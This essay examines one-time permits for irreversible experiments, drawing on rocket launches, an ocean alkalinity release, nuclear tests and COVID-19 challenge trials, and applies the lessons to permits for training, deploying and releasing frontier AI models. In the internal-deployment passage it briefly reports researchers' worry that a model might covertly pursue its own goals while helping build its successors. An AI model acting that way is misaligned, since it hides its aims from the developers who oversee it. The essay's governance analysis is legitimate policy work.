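# One-Time Permits for Irreversible, High-Stakes Experiments and Their Application to Frontier AI

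## What a one-time permit is, and which AI decisions it could cover

A one-time permit is official permission for one specified act, such as a weapons test, an AI training run or the release of an AI model, and it lapses once the act is over. Governments have used such permits for activities that are dangerous or hard to undo, such as nuclear explosions, trials in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers, and experiments that could make a virus more dangerous. Some researchers and lawmakers want similar permits for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

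*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit in US administrative law as an agency's discretionary permission, reviewable by the courts, to do something that a statute otherwise forbids. It places permits between exemptions, where nobody needs permission, and prohibitions, where nobody can get it. The paper distinguishes general permits, which allow a whole category of activity unless the agency withdraws its approval, from specific permits, which the agency grants only after examining the particular case. A one-time permit is a specific permit that ends when the permitted act is done. Many specific permits last longer, such as a factory's permit to discharge waste water, which may run for years and then come up for renewal.

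### Permits, licences, approvals and notices

An operator licence gives an organisation standing permission to carry out a type of activity. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches in the United States, used to offer both an operator licence and something close to a one-time permit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a launch-specific licence covered one type of rocket flying from one site with the same launch parameters. It listed each launch by name or mission and ended after the last launch or on its expiry date, whichever came first. A launch operator licence lasted five years and covered a family of rockets, a range of launch parameters and whole classes of payload.

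The rules behind both licences no longer apply to new applications, according to the FAA's *Licenses, Permits and Approvals*. A single vehicle operator licence has replaced both. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Launch and Reentry License Requirements* (2020), it can cover one launch or many and last up to five years. The FAA still checks every payload, and its limits on risk to the public apply to each launch, but it does not need to make a new licensing decision before each one.

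A product approval covers every unit of the product. When the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug, the manufacturer may sell any number of doses for the approved use. This makes sense because each dose is chemically the same as those in the trials.

A notification rule does not require permission. Under the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a company whose general-purpose model meets a threshold of training computation must tell the Commission within two weeks of meeting it, or of learning that it will, but does not have to wait for an answer. Biber and Ruhl describe a system halfway between notification and a permit, called notice of intent, in which the applicant notifies the agency and may proceed unless the agency moves to stop it. Deemed approval, which grants permission automatically when a reviewer misses a deadline, has much the same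 effect, because a case is allowed if the agency is too busy to look at it.

### The parts of a permit

In August 2025, the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI), a research centre in Massachusetts, released sodium hydroxide into the Gulf of Maine under a research permit from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The small experiment tested whether more alkaline seawater absorbs more carbon dioxide. The table breaks the permit into the eight parts that any one-time permit needs.

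| Part | What it settles | In the ocean permit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of approval | What one decision covers | One study at one location, with up to about 17,000 gallons of solution |
| Referral | Who brings the case to a reviewer | The applicant, because the law forbids the release without a permit |
| Decision | Who decides, and by what test | The EPA, which weighs scientific merit against potential damage |
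| Conditions | How the work must proceed | Place, timing, maximum rate and method of release |
| Stop conditions | Which events, fixed in advance, must halt the work | Sighting of whales, sea turtles or other protected species |
| Expiry | When permission ends | After 18 months at the latest |
| Monitoring | Who watches, and who receives the results | The researchers measure the water and report to the EPA |
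| Sanction | What follows a breach | The EPA can alter or revoke the permit |

Most of these terms appeared in draft in the EPA's *Notice of Permit Applications and Tentative Determinations* (2024). Some were exact. For example, the crew had to slow the release or speed up the ship if seawater in the treated patch was at risk of staying above pH 9 for more than an hour.

WHOI first applied for separate permits for two releases, one of 6,600 gallons near Martha's Vineyard and a later one of up to ten times as much in deeper water. Separate permits would let the EPA study the result of the first release and, if necessary, change or revoke permission for the second. The EPA's *LOC-NESS Wilkinson Basin Study Research Permit* records that WHOI withdrew the smaller application after more laboratory work and talks with fishing organisations. The EPA issued the permit for the larger release in April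 2025, eleven months after WHOI completed its application. By then, the maximum volume had fallen to about a quarter of the original figure, according to WHOI's *LOC-NESS Project Receives EPA Permit* (2025).

The release took six hours, with federal regulators among the observers. Scientists tracked the patch for four more days. WHOI's *Preliminary results from the first EPA-permitted ocean alkalinity enhancement (OAE) field trial* (2026) reported that acidity returned to normal within the expected time and that the team found no measurable effect on plankton or on fish and lobster larvae. Effects on fisheries remain uncertain.

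Eleven months is a long review for six hours of work, and Biber and Ruhl would reserve such review for activities that are both risky and different from one instance to the next. They recommend general permits where the risk is low and the instances are alike. They also note that the fixed costs of applying burden small applicants most and favour firms that have been through the process before.

Two of the eight parts, referral and the stop condition, cause most of the trouble in practice. The law required referral in WHOI's ocean case, but some systems rely on self-referral, in which the applicant or funder decides whether a project needs outside review at all. The stop condition depends on the information that triggers it. For example, when a rocket operator relies on aborting a flight to protect the public, FAA rules require it to set safety limits beforehand. The rocket's safety system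 must end the flight if live data show that the rocket has crossed a limit, or if the tracking data become invalid and the rocket might cross one undetected.

### Three kinds of irreversibility

Compensation cannot undo some harms, such as a death caused by falling debris. A permit can help with such harms only by making them less likely.

Another problem is that some releases cannot be recalled. WHOI could not have recovered its sodium hydroxide from the sea, but the release was tolerable because the sea diluted it within days. An escaped virus may not fade this way because it copies itself, and a file on the internet persists because people copy it. A cap on quantity was useful in the ocean permit, but it does little against a virus or a file, since one copy can be enough to spread.

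The third difficulty is that people cannot unlearn what an experiment teaches them. If researchers discover which mutations help a virus to spread, they can destroy every sample and still know how to make the virus again. Revoking the permit afterwards would not remove that knowledge, so the reviewer has to decide before the experiment or, at the latest, before the researchers publish.

These kinds often occur together, and they affect which precedents are worth studying. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) looked at seven regulated fields for lessons about AI, including nuclear reactors, experimental aircraft and drugs. They gave most weight to dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, which they judged closest to AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly both the thing itself and its harm can spread.

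### How small risks add up

Suppose that one act carries a probability *p* of disaster. It passes safely with probability 1 − *p*. If the acts are independent, *n* of them all pass safely with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A 1% risk of disaster taken 30 times therefore gives a total risk of 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. After 69 such acts, a disaster is more likely than not. *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, a US Geological Survey page, applies the same formula to a house on a floodplain, where a 1% chance of flooding each year becomes 26% over a 30-year mortgage. To keep the total risk below 1% over 30 acts, each act can carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 3,000.

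A reviewer who takes applications one at a time may never consider their combined risk. The reviewer may reasonably decide each time that the benefits of the act justify a 1% risk. After thirty such approvals, the combined risk is 26%, even though nobody decided to accept a risk that large.

Satellite re-entry is a documented case of how checking spacecraft one at a time can miss their combined risk. A 2001 US government guideline sets the acceptable risk of a casualty at less than 1 in 10,000 for an object that re-enters the atmosphere. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellite networks, applied its own check to each spacecraft separately. In *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023), the FAA told Congress that this approach "does not account for cumulative risk".

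Pardini and Anselmo (2026), in *The risk on the ground and in the airspace*, estimated the expected casualties from each uncontrolled re-entry, summed them over a year to get a total *E*, and calculated the chance of at least one casualty as 1 − e^(−*E*). This is the formula above adapted to many small and unequal risks. For 2024, they put the chance for people on the ground at 5% to 10%, with an uncertainty of a factor of two or three. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of uncontrolled re-entries grew sevenfold and the risk on the ground grew three- to fourfold. The average risk per object therefore fell by roughly half, and a reviewer who assessed objects one at a time would have seen only that fall and missed the rise in total risk.

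The satellites show how the assumption of independence can fail. The FAA projected 0.6 casualties a year by 2035, which by Pardini and Anselmo's formula is a 45% chance of at least one each year. The projection assumed that twelve planned networks would be in full operation and that pieces of SpaceX's Starlink satellites would survive re-entry. SpaceX reported that its satellites burn up completely. If so, the increase in risk over the 2023 level is minimal, so much of the forecast depends on this one fact about Starlink satellites.

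In the extreme case, where a single hidden flaw ruins either all of 30 acts or none of them, a 1% risk per act means a 1% chance of at least one disaster, but if the flaw exists, all 30 acts end in disaster. If at most one of the acts could go wrong, the chance would be 30%. The risk per act, *p*, can also change. A team can learn from each test and become safer, or it can grow careless after twenty successes and try something larger.

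Biber and Ruhl note that case-by-case permits give an agency the data to estimate the total harm from many permits, because it can pool what applicants submit. US law on filling wetlands goes further for general permits, which the agency may issue only if the harm is low both in each instance and across all instances together. A one-time permit has no such test built in, so someone has to be responsible for the total.

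### Where permission could come in the life of a model

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides the making of a frontier model into assembling the computer hardware, training and deployment, and notes that a government could license any or all of these. In his example, Microsoft, which supplied the computers for OpenAI's ChatGPT, would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to deploy it. The data-centre licence is effectively an operator licence. Training and deployment look more like single acts, though each contains several points where a government could intervene.

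The first stage is pretraining, in which thousands of chips process huge amounts of data to adjust the model's weights, a large set of numbers that start out random. Engineers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and the EU's notification threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Starting a run is among the easiest decisions to undo, because the developer can halt it and delete the weights, losing mainly time and money. The exception is theft, since Smith warns that rival states could steal a model trained in a poorly secured data centre, and a permit that applied only at deployment would come too late to prevent this. But a reviewer deciding before pretraining would have no finished model to test, and would have to judge from plans, security arrangements and the behaviour of earlier models.

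Later training turns the pretrained model into a usable one, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions or to work with software tools. Developers can keep earlier versions and return to them, so this stage too is largely reversible. But it is hard to decide what a single approval should cover, because a model can change a great deal without a new pretraining run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define what counts as one model under the EU's own rules. A model's life begins at the start of the large pretraining run, according to a news report, PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Whatever the original developer does to the model after that counts as the same model, according to a law firm summary, Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI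 Models* (2025). Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. The EU uses these definitions to apply duties and notices, but in a permit system they would let a developer go on training indefinitely under a single approval.

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, can begin well before the public hears of the model. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, above all for AI research. Switching such a model off is easier than undoing what it has already done, because code it wrote may be running throughout the company and research results stay known. Stix and colleagues worry in particular about a model that covertly pursues its own goals while helping to build its successors. They examined more than 20 enacted and proposed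 legal texts in the United States and the EU and found that the word "deploy" could in most cases extend to internal use. It would be better to name internal deployment explicitly in a permit meant to cover it.

Release as a service gives outsiders access over the internet while the developer keeps the weights. The developer can watch for misuse, add safeguards or withdraw the model, but it cannot take back answers already given, undo harm done with them or erase what users have learnt. Smith thinks many models will probably show new capabilities and weaknesses after release, even after careful testing, and would therefore make monitoring a condition of the licence.

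Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. Anyone can download, copy and modify the files, as with Meta's Llama models, and the developer cannot recall the copies or restore safeguards that others have removed. A reviewer has far more evidence at this stage than at the start of pretraining, but a mistake is far harder to correct. The total risk from repeated acts also becomes hard to limit, because no regulator counts how often people retrain or run copies. A permit to publish one release therefore allows, in practice, everything that anyone later does with the model.

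## Nuclear tests: from presidential decisions on single shots to yearly programmes

Between 1945 and 1962, the United States carried out 235 atmospheric nuclear tests on its own territory and in the Pacific and Atlantic. By the time it stopped testing in 1992, it had set off more than a thousand nuclear explosions, most of them underground in Nevada. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Act allowed the government's weapon-makers to test only with the president's express consent, which they had to obtain at least once a year.

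A one-time permit suits a nuclear test well because each test has a date, a place, a device and an expected yield (the energy of the explosion, measured in kilotons, or thousands of tons of TNT). But the Act did not specify how many tests one consent could cover, and presidents usually approved them in batches, which varied in size. President Eisenhower approved one series before anyone had listed its shots, President Kennedy tried to decide on each atmospheric test himself, and by the late 1970s one signature covered a full year of tests.

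### Series and lists, 1956 to 1962

In December 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that developed nuclear weapons, asked President Eisenhower to approve the next year's tests in Nevada. It wanted about 25 nuclear shots, plus ten or more safety tests to check that a fire or accident would not start a nuclear reaction in a weapon. It explained what the tests were for, such as proving warheads about to enter production and trying out parts of hydrogen bombs. But it could not yet list the individual shots because its laboratories were still studying the results of the previous series. Eisenhower still approved the scale of the series and how it would be conducted.

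The AEC did accept some general conditions. It would limit yields, fire only in favourable weather and place the devices to reduce local fallout. It also promised to return with a schedule and ask permission to use up the plutonium and enriched uranium in the devices. This second request would let the president review the actual shots before they took place. The series, renamed Plumbbob, ran from May to October 1957 and included 29 tests.

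Eisenhower approved the 1958 tests in stages. In June, he approved extra shots for Hardtack, a series already under way in the Pacific, and a short autumn series in Nevada. In August, he offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. A week later, in *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission*, McCone (1958) proposed that the AEC first complete nine nuclear detonations in Nevada, six of them already planned, and up to seven safety tests. An attachment gave the approximate date, conditions, expected yield and purpose of each shot. Five would yield less than one kiloton, and the largest would yield 20 kilotons.

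Eisenhower's involvement had some effect. After talking to him, the AEC dropped a high-yield missile warhead test in the Pacific that the Defense Department had requested. But McCone left the Nevada list open, since the AEC would spend the following week considering whether to add small shots or swap some for others. He also did not need a second permission, because the plutonium and uranium that Eisenhower had released in June would cover the new tests too.

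Eisenhower approved the plan on 29 August. Between 12 September and 30 October, the United States fired 37 devices in Nevada, including safety tests, compared with 16 in McCone's letter. McCone wrote before the additions, so we cannot tell from his letter whether Eisenhower approved them separately. The approaching halt clearly encouraged the AEC to test more while it could.

Testing stopped until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. Kennedy allowed underground tests again within weeks but was stricter about the atmosphere. By mid-November, he had instructed a committee of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on foreign and defence policy, to bring each atmospheric test to him for decision. A test had to meet four conditions:

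- It would provide information of substantial importance to national defence.
- There was no other way to get the information with reasonable time and effort.
- The testers would minimise fallout in every practicable way.
- The military need outweighed the desirability of avoiding all fallout.

Tests of finished warheads or complete weapon systems also required a convincing case of unusual need. This came close to a one-time permit for each explosion. However, Kennedy wanted the AEC to be ready in four months and to fit the tests into about three months, which left little time to study one result before deciding on the next test.

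In April 1962, AEC chairman Seaborg asked Kennedy to approve 26 tests and two contingency items at once (*Letter from Seaborg to President Kennedy*). He called the programme firm but wanted the flexibility to add, substitute or modify tests, and promised to ask Kennedy about any major change. The AEC would fire the contingency devices only if experimental results made it necessary, and it planned to notify Kennedy's staff first but not to ask for a fresh decision.

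Some of the tests would fire a complete weapon, such as a Polaris missile with a live warhead. Seaborg asked for approval before the Defense Department had finished studying their safety. He also warned that if a missile malfunctioned, its crew would have to abort the flight and the warhead would probably sink in the deep sea. His request for plutonium and uranium did not allow for such losses. He wrote that he would not ask for more but would "assume authorization" from Kennedy's approval of the letter. In 1957, the tests had been reviewed a second time when this material was released, but under Seaborg's plan a failed test would release more of it without another review.

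Four rockets carrying warheads for the series' high-altitude tests failed between June and October 1962. One of them burned on its launch pad at Johnston Island and contaminated the area with plutonium. Seaborg had expected some shots to slip into July, but the series lasted until November. By then, it had produced 31 explosions in the Pacific, with a total yield of about 38 megatons (millions of tons of TNT). Early planning papers had projected about 21.

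Seaborg's list may have complied with Kennedy's rule, since the AEC had sent the White House its reasons for every test and Kennedy could have struck any of them out. But deciding on each test separately would have let him learn from the early tests before he decided on the later ones. The EPA could have done the same if WHOI had kept its two ocean releases under separate permits.

### A year at a time

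After a treaty ended US atmospheric testing in 1963, tests moved underground, where there was less public pressure to justify each one. By the late 1970s, presidents were approving tests one fiscal year at a time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) records part of this change from the military leadership's viewpoint. In March 1977, the Chiefs complained that the National Security Council had no specific procedure for reviewing underground tests. In September, they supported a request for the president to approve the entire 12-month programme for fiscal 1978, code-named Cresset.

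Their chairman and the defence secretary recommended approval in October, on the understanding that a one-year programme would not reduce any agency's right to review the tests. They also suggested an update after about six months. For the next year's programme, Quicksilver, they asked the president in 1978 to let the Department of Energy, by then responsible for the weapons, substitute tests, because they expected military requirements, priorities and the lessons from earlier tests to change.

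These reasons were sensible, since the purpose of testing is to learn and a fixed list could have committed the laboratories to explosions that nobody needed any more. But once officials could swap one test for another, the president was approving an amount and kind of testing more than particular explosions.

*The Nuclear Testing Program*, a later account of testing in Nevada, describes the yearly cycle as routine. The Defense Department, the Energy Department and the weapons laboratories drew up a programme, and the energy secretary proposed it in a letter to the president. The letter went through the NSC, which collected comments from its members. The Atomic Energy Act required presidential consent at least once a year, so a single approval could not cover a longer period without a change in the law.

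Environmental review also covered a year's tests at once. *Underground Nuclear Testing Program, Nevada Test Site*, an assessment for fiscal 1977, covered explosions of up to one megaton each. It found the work was essentially the same as before and its effects would not differ significantly from those already described. Comparing each year with the last can reveal a sudden change but miss harm that builds up over decades, much as checks on single satellites missed the combined risk of their re-entries.

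### Safety decisions on each shot

Safety decisions stayed specific to each explosion. The main danger of an underground test is that radioactive gas will reach the surface. The risk depends on the depth of the device, the plug in the shaft, the surrounding rock and its water content. These vary from one hole to the next, so underground tests fit Biber and Ruhl's case for individual review.

The laboratory responsible for a test presented its geological data and its plans for sealing the shaft to the Containment Evaluation Panel, a group of specialists. Each member recorded how confident they were that the explosion would stay contained. The panel could only advise, and a senior official at headquarters then had to authorise each detonation. On the day of the test, the test controller in Nevada could still postpone the shot, for example if the wind might carry a leak towards people.

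The panel took this form after an accident. On 18 December 1970, the AEC fired Baneberry, a 10-kiloton device buried about 275 metres deep in Nevada. Three and a half minutes later, a fissure opened in the ground and released about 6.7 million curies of radioactive gas and dust (one curie is 37 billion decays per second). The release exposed 86 workers at the site. Two exposed men died of leukaemia in 1974. A federal court later found that the government had been negligent but that the radiation had not caused their illness.

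Investigators found that the leak occurred because the clay around the device held far more water than the planners had realised. The AEC stopped testing for six months. It reorganised an existing review group into the Containment Evaluation Panel, brought in more outside experts and required more data on the geology of each site. According to an official count from 1989, all the tests from 1971 to 1988 released about 54,000 curies, less than 1% of what escaped from Baneberry. The review of each shot probably explains much of the reduction, though better methods of sealing the shafts would have helped even without the reviews.

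A leak could also cause a diplomatic dispute, because the 1963 treaty banned underground tests that spread radioactive debris across a border. Kennedy therefore created a separate committee for tests that might lead another country to allege a violation. *Procedures for Approval of Certain Nuclear Tests* (Kirkpatrick, 1963), a CIA memorandum, lists what an agency had to study before such a test, including the spread of debris, effects on the atmosphere, the chance that foreigners would detect the explosion, anything visible from outside and the likely publicity. The CIA assigned its scientists to the technical questions and its analysts to foreign reactions.

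### Treaties and the end of testing

Presidential approval restrained testing only as much as the president wanted. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 set a firmer limit by banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and the United States has not tested in any of them since. Planners preparing for the 1962 series had already called for a second series about a year later, with more dramatic advances in weapon design. The treaty prevented it from taking place in the atmosphere.

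The treaty did not limit the number of tests, and the United States went on to carry out roughly 700 more underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treated a vigorous underground programme as one of the treaty's accompanying safeguards, along with well-funded laboratories and readiness to resume atmospheric testing. In 1977 they judged support for underground testing only marginally adequate. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it also gave the military an argument for more underground tests.

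The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts that arguments about Soviet cheating were still holding it up in the US Senate during the Reagan administration. The treaty did not take effect until 1990, although the US and Soviet governments had said they would respect the limit from 1976. The unratified treaty was therefore a tighter limit than the US government's environmental assessment for fiscal 1977, which allowed for explosions nearly seven times as large. It helped that other countries could estimate an explosion's size from its seismic waves, even if they argued about the accuracy of the estimates.

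A complete ban was much harder to agree on. When President Carter's administration negotiated over one in 1977 and 1978, the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States needed some tests to find faults in existing weapons, replace ageing ones and fit warheads to new missiles. They also doubted that the planned network of seismic stations could detect very small explosions. They argued that the Soviet Union might test in secret and keep its designers in practice while American designers lost their skills. The State Department and the US arms control agency thought a ban would discourage other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, but the Joint Chiefs saw no evidence that countries decided on that basis.

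The administration and the Joint Chiefs also disagreed about how long the ban should last. The administration considered a treaty lasting three to five years, and the Joint Chiefs preferred three years with a guaranteed return to testing over five years without that guarantee. They also wanted any ban to start late enough for the laboratories to finish testing key systems, which would have encouraged a rush of tests like the one in 1958. In June 1978, they acknowledged that Carter had overruled them and chosen a ban that permitted no nuclear yield, but the negotiations ended without a treaty.

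The last US nuclear explosion took place on 23 September 1992. Congress then passed a law that imposed a nine-month moratorium, allowed up to 15 more tests before October 1996, and banned testing after that unless another country tested. Unlike the yearly approvals, this law capped the total over several years. President Clinton extended the moratorium and used none of the 15 tests. A treaty banning all nuclear explosions followed in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. The ban in the 1992 law ended when India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and the halt has since depended mainly on presidents choosing to maintain it.

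In October 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of War, the new name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Energy Department tests nuclear weapons, not the Department of War. It does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people took the order to mean explosive tests, others missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the matter. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in early November that the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions. Specialists quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge.

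The halt on nuclear explosions appeared to be holding in autumn 2026. On 30 September, the National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) connected the experiment with allegations that China is testing in secret. In a "decoupled" test, the device explodes inside a large cavity, which muffles the seismic waves. The Joint Chiefs' worry about detecting small explosions is therefore still relevant nearly 50 years later.

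### Presidential approval of other large experiments

In July 1962, a high-altitude test in Kennedy's Pacific series created a belt of radiation around the Earth that disabled several satellites. Nine months later, Kennedy issued *National Security Action Memorandum No. 235* (1963), which extended the requirement for presidential approval beyond nuclear weapons to large scientific or technological experiments whose effects on the environment might be "significant or protracted".

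The head of the agency sponsoring an experiment had to notify the president's science adviser early enough for the government to modify, postpone or cancel it. The agency also had to submit a detailed evaluation of the experiment's importance and possible effects. The adviser checked whether the agency had properly weighed the need for the experiment against the possible harm, could request more studies or carry out an independent one, and then made a recommendation. No experiment that might have significant or protracted adverse effects could go ahead without Kennedy's approval.

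The memorandum relied on agencies to refer their own projects, but an agency could not avoid review just by concluding that its experiment was safe. An experiment qualified for review if it could lead to allegations of such effects, at home or abroad, even if the agency was confident that the allegations would prove unfounded. The national security adviser decided case by case how to review experiments with major implications for national security, including atmospheric nuclear tests.

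Carter's administration replaced the memorandum in December 1977 with Presidential Directive/NSC-25. *Launch Approval Processes for the Space Nuclear Power and Propulsion Enterprise* (Buenconsejo, Lal and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the full text. The directive kept most of Kennedy's procedure, including the rule about allegations, and added environmental impact statements for major federal actions. But it required the president's approval only for experiments that might have "particularly serious or protracted adverse effects". If the effects might be only "serious or protracted", the head of the sponsoring agency could approve the experiment, with advice from other agencies where appropriate. The directive does not define the difference between the two categories, so the agency had some discretion to keep a decision for itself.

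Its ninth paragraph set up a separate procedure for launching nuclear materials into space. A launch carrying more than a fixed amount of radioactivity needed the president's approval, although the director of the White House science office could give it on the president's behalf. Most of these launches carry plutonium, whose heat keeps a spacecraft warm or generates its electricity. According to *Nuclear Launch Safety Approval Processes for U.S. Missions* (Wilcox, 2010), the Energy Department analysed possible accidents, an interagency panel formed for that mission reviewed the analysis, and NASA then asked the White House for approval. The safety analysis and review took three to five years.

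Each launch therefore had something close to a one-time permit, and each review started almost from scratch. Buenconsejo and colleagues interviewed nearly 60 specialists and found that approval took an average of six and a half years, including environmental review, and cost at least $32 million. A heater containing two grams of plutonium went through the same process as a generator containing more than three kilograms. Reviewers had no criteria for how much analysis was enough, so they continued until the money ran out. The final decision had become "a functional formality", because the White House science office had little time to study the material and agencies expected it to approve.

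The process did have benefits, since the reviewers were independent of the mission and their analysis sometimes led to a safer spacecraft or launch vehicle. There was also reason for caution. In 1964 a US navigation satellite failed to reach orbit and released its plutonium into the atmosphere as it burned up. Engineers then redesigned the generators to survive re-entry, and those from two later failed missions, in 1968 and 1970, came down intact. But Buenconsejo and colleagues found it unclear whether the long and costly approval process itself had made launches safer.

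In August 2019, *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems* (Trump, 2019) replaced the directive's ninth paragraph with a new system. It left the other eight paragraphs in place, including the general rule on large experiments. It is unclear how often any president has used that rule to decide on an experiment on Earth.

The new system sorts government launches into three tiers:

| Tier | Which launches | Who decides |
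|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive sources up to a fixed limit | Head of the sponsoring agency |
| II | Larger sources, reactors using low-enriched uranium, or at least a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that gives someone 5 to 25 rem of radiation | Head of the sponsoring agency, after an outside board reviews the safety analysis |
| III | Reactors using other fuels, or at least a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that gives someone more than 25 rem | The president, or the director of the White House science office |

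For comparison, the average American receives about 0.36 rem a year from natural and human sources. A small plutonium heater would normally fall in the first tier, while the generators that power Mars rovers exceed that tier's limit. The review board, now permanent, can point out gaps in an agency's analysis, but its task does not include doing its own analysis to fill them.

Trump also allowed an agency to establish the safety of a nuclear system once, under stated conditions, and rely on that work for later missions. The agency has to do new analysis only for the ways a mission departs from those conditions. Each launch still needs its own authorisation. In an April memorandum, the White House (2026) told officials to look for further efficiencies in launch approval, including safety analysis that covers a nuclear system across several missions.

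## Human challenge trials: infecting volunteers under a fixed protocol

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine or treatment. They choose the strain, the dose and the moment of exposure, so they can learn from a few dozen people what might take thousands in an ordinary trial. Researchers have infected volunteers with influenza since the 1930s, according to *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*, and the method is still spreading to new countries. *Five adult volunteers infected with weakened dengue virus* (CNA, June 2026) describes a study in Singapore that will follow its volunteers for three years. Canada's first influenza challenge trial was under way by September 2026, according to *A Canadian first* (Chin, 2026).

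Reviewers approve a protocol that sets out who may take part, which strain and dose they receive, how doctors monitor them and when the trial must stop. One approval covers a group of infections. Researchers must go back to the reviewers to make any important change to the protocol, whereas the AEC could swap nuclear tests on an approved list.

### How researchers get permission

The sponsor, usually a university or a company, submits the protocol to a research ethics committee made up of specialists and members of the public. If the trial tests a drug or vaccine, the medicines regulator normally has to approve it too. The sponsor also sets up an independent safety board to review the data as they come in. Volunteers must give informed consent. *Human challenge trials for vaccine development*, guidance that the World Health Organization adopted in 2016, covers only healthy adults who are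 able to give that consent.

Nobody knows at first how people will react to the strain at the chosen dose, so researchers infect a few "sentinel" volunteers and wait before infecting more. If the dose infects too few people, they can raise it in steps, with a safety review before each one. The protocol also specifies a rescue treatment and the symptoms for which doctors should give it. In the UK, researchers need the ethics committee's approval before acting on any substantial amendment to the protocol, but they can take urgent safety measures immediately.

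### The UK COVID-19 trial

In 2020, the UK government commissioned the world's first trial to infect volunteers with the virus that causes COVID-19. The Health Research Authority, which oversees ethics committees in England, assembled a special committee of 12 experts and six lay members from across the UK. Writing on the members' behalf in *UK Research Ethics Committee's review of the global first SARS-CoV-2 human infection*, Davies (2021) says they prepared by debating whether such trials were inherently unethical and by reviewing a mock application. The committee received Imperial College London's application in early 2021 and approved it on 16 February, according to the Health Research Authority's *COVID-19 human challenge studies*.

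The committee based its review on eight criteria that WHO had published in May 2020:

| WHO criterion | How the UK committee applied it |
|---|---|
| Strong scientific justification | Accepted the first study only as a step towards later ones |
| Benefits likely to outweigh risks | Examined rates of hospital treatment, intensive care, death and long COVID |
| Consultation with the public and experts | Considered a survey of 2,137 people and nine online focus groups |
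| Coordination with funders, policymakers and regulators | Considered the role of a government board that included outside scientists |
| High-quality site | Accepted an accredited isolation unit at the Royal Free Hospital in London |
| Selection of low-risk participants | Accepted a personal risk calculator, despite advice against using it for individual clinical decisions |
| Review by a specialised committee | Drew members with experience of vaccine studies and trials in healthy volunteers |
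| Rigorous consent | Asked for recorded interviews and a quiz that volunteers had to pass |

The applicants estimated that 0.8 to 3.9 in every 1,000 infected people under 30 would need hospital treatment and 1.2 to 6.1 in every 100,000 would die. The study could expose up to 90 volunteers, according to Medical Xpress' *UK study that will infect volunteers with COVID approved* (2021). If all 90 had become infected, those rates would imply a 7% to 30% chance of at least one hospital admission and a chance of between about 1 in 900 and 1 in 180 of at least one death. The actual risk was probably lower, since the researchers screened out people with known risk factors and did not aim to infect everyone.

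The first study was meant to find a suitable dose. The committee thought this had "extremely limited, if any, value" by itself, and accepted it because the applicants planned later studies of immunity, vaccines and treatments, each of which would need a separate application. But justifying the first study by the later ones puts some pressure on later reviewers to approve them, because if they refuse, the first volunteers will have taken their risk for little.

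Some of the committee's questions changed the trial. For example, members worried that a seriously ill volunteer might not find an intensive-care bed during a wave of infections, or might take one from another patient. The researchers agreed not to infect any group until a panel of local critical-care leaders had given a favourable opinion. On other points, the committee mostly accepted the researchers' answers. It doubted the value of remdesivir, the antiviral drug they proposed as a rescue treatment, but let them use it.

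Davies acknowledges that working so closely with the applicants could look like collusion. One committee member who helped them improve the consent process took only a limited part in the later debate on it. The committee did not vote but recorded dissenting views, and Davies concedes that "reasonable people may feel we have made the wrong decision".

The medicines regulator checked how the manufacturer had made the virus. But the study tested no medicine, so it did not count as a clinical trial under UK rules, and the main decision fell to the ethics committee. A trial of a new cold remedy would have needed the regulator's authorisation as well.

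### What happened to the volunteers

In *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge*, Killingley, Mann and colleagues first gave the virus to three sentinels, then to seven more people. They planned to give these ten remdesivir as soon as two consecutive swabs showed the virus, even if the volunteers felt well. After reviewing the results, the safety board and the trial's steering committee judged the early remdesivir unnecessary. Three new sentinels went without it, followed by groups of seven, seven and nine. The rescue treatment was now an antibody drug for anyone with warning signs such as a persistent fever or low blood oxygen, and nobody needed it.

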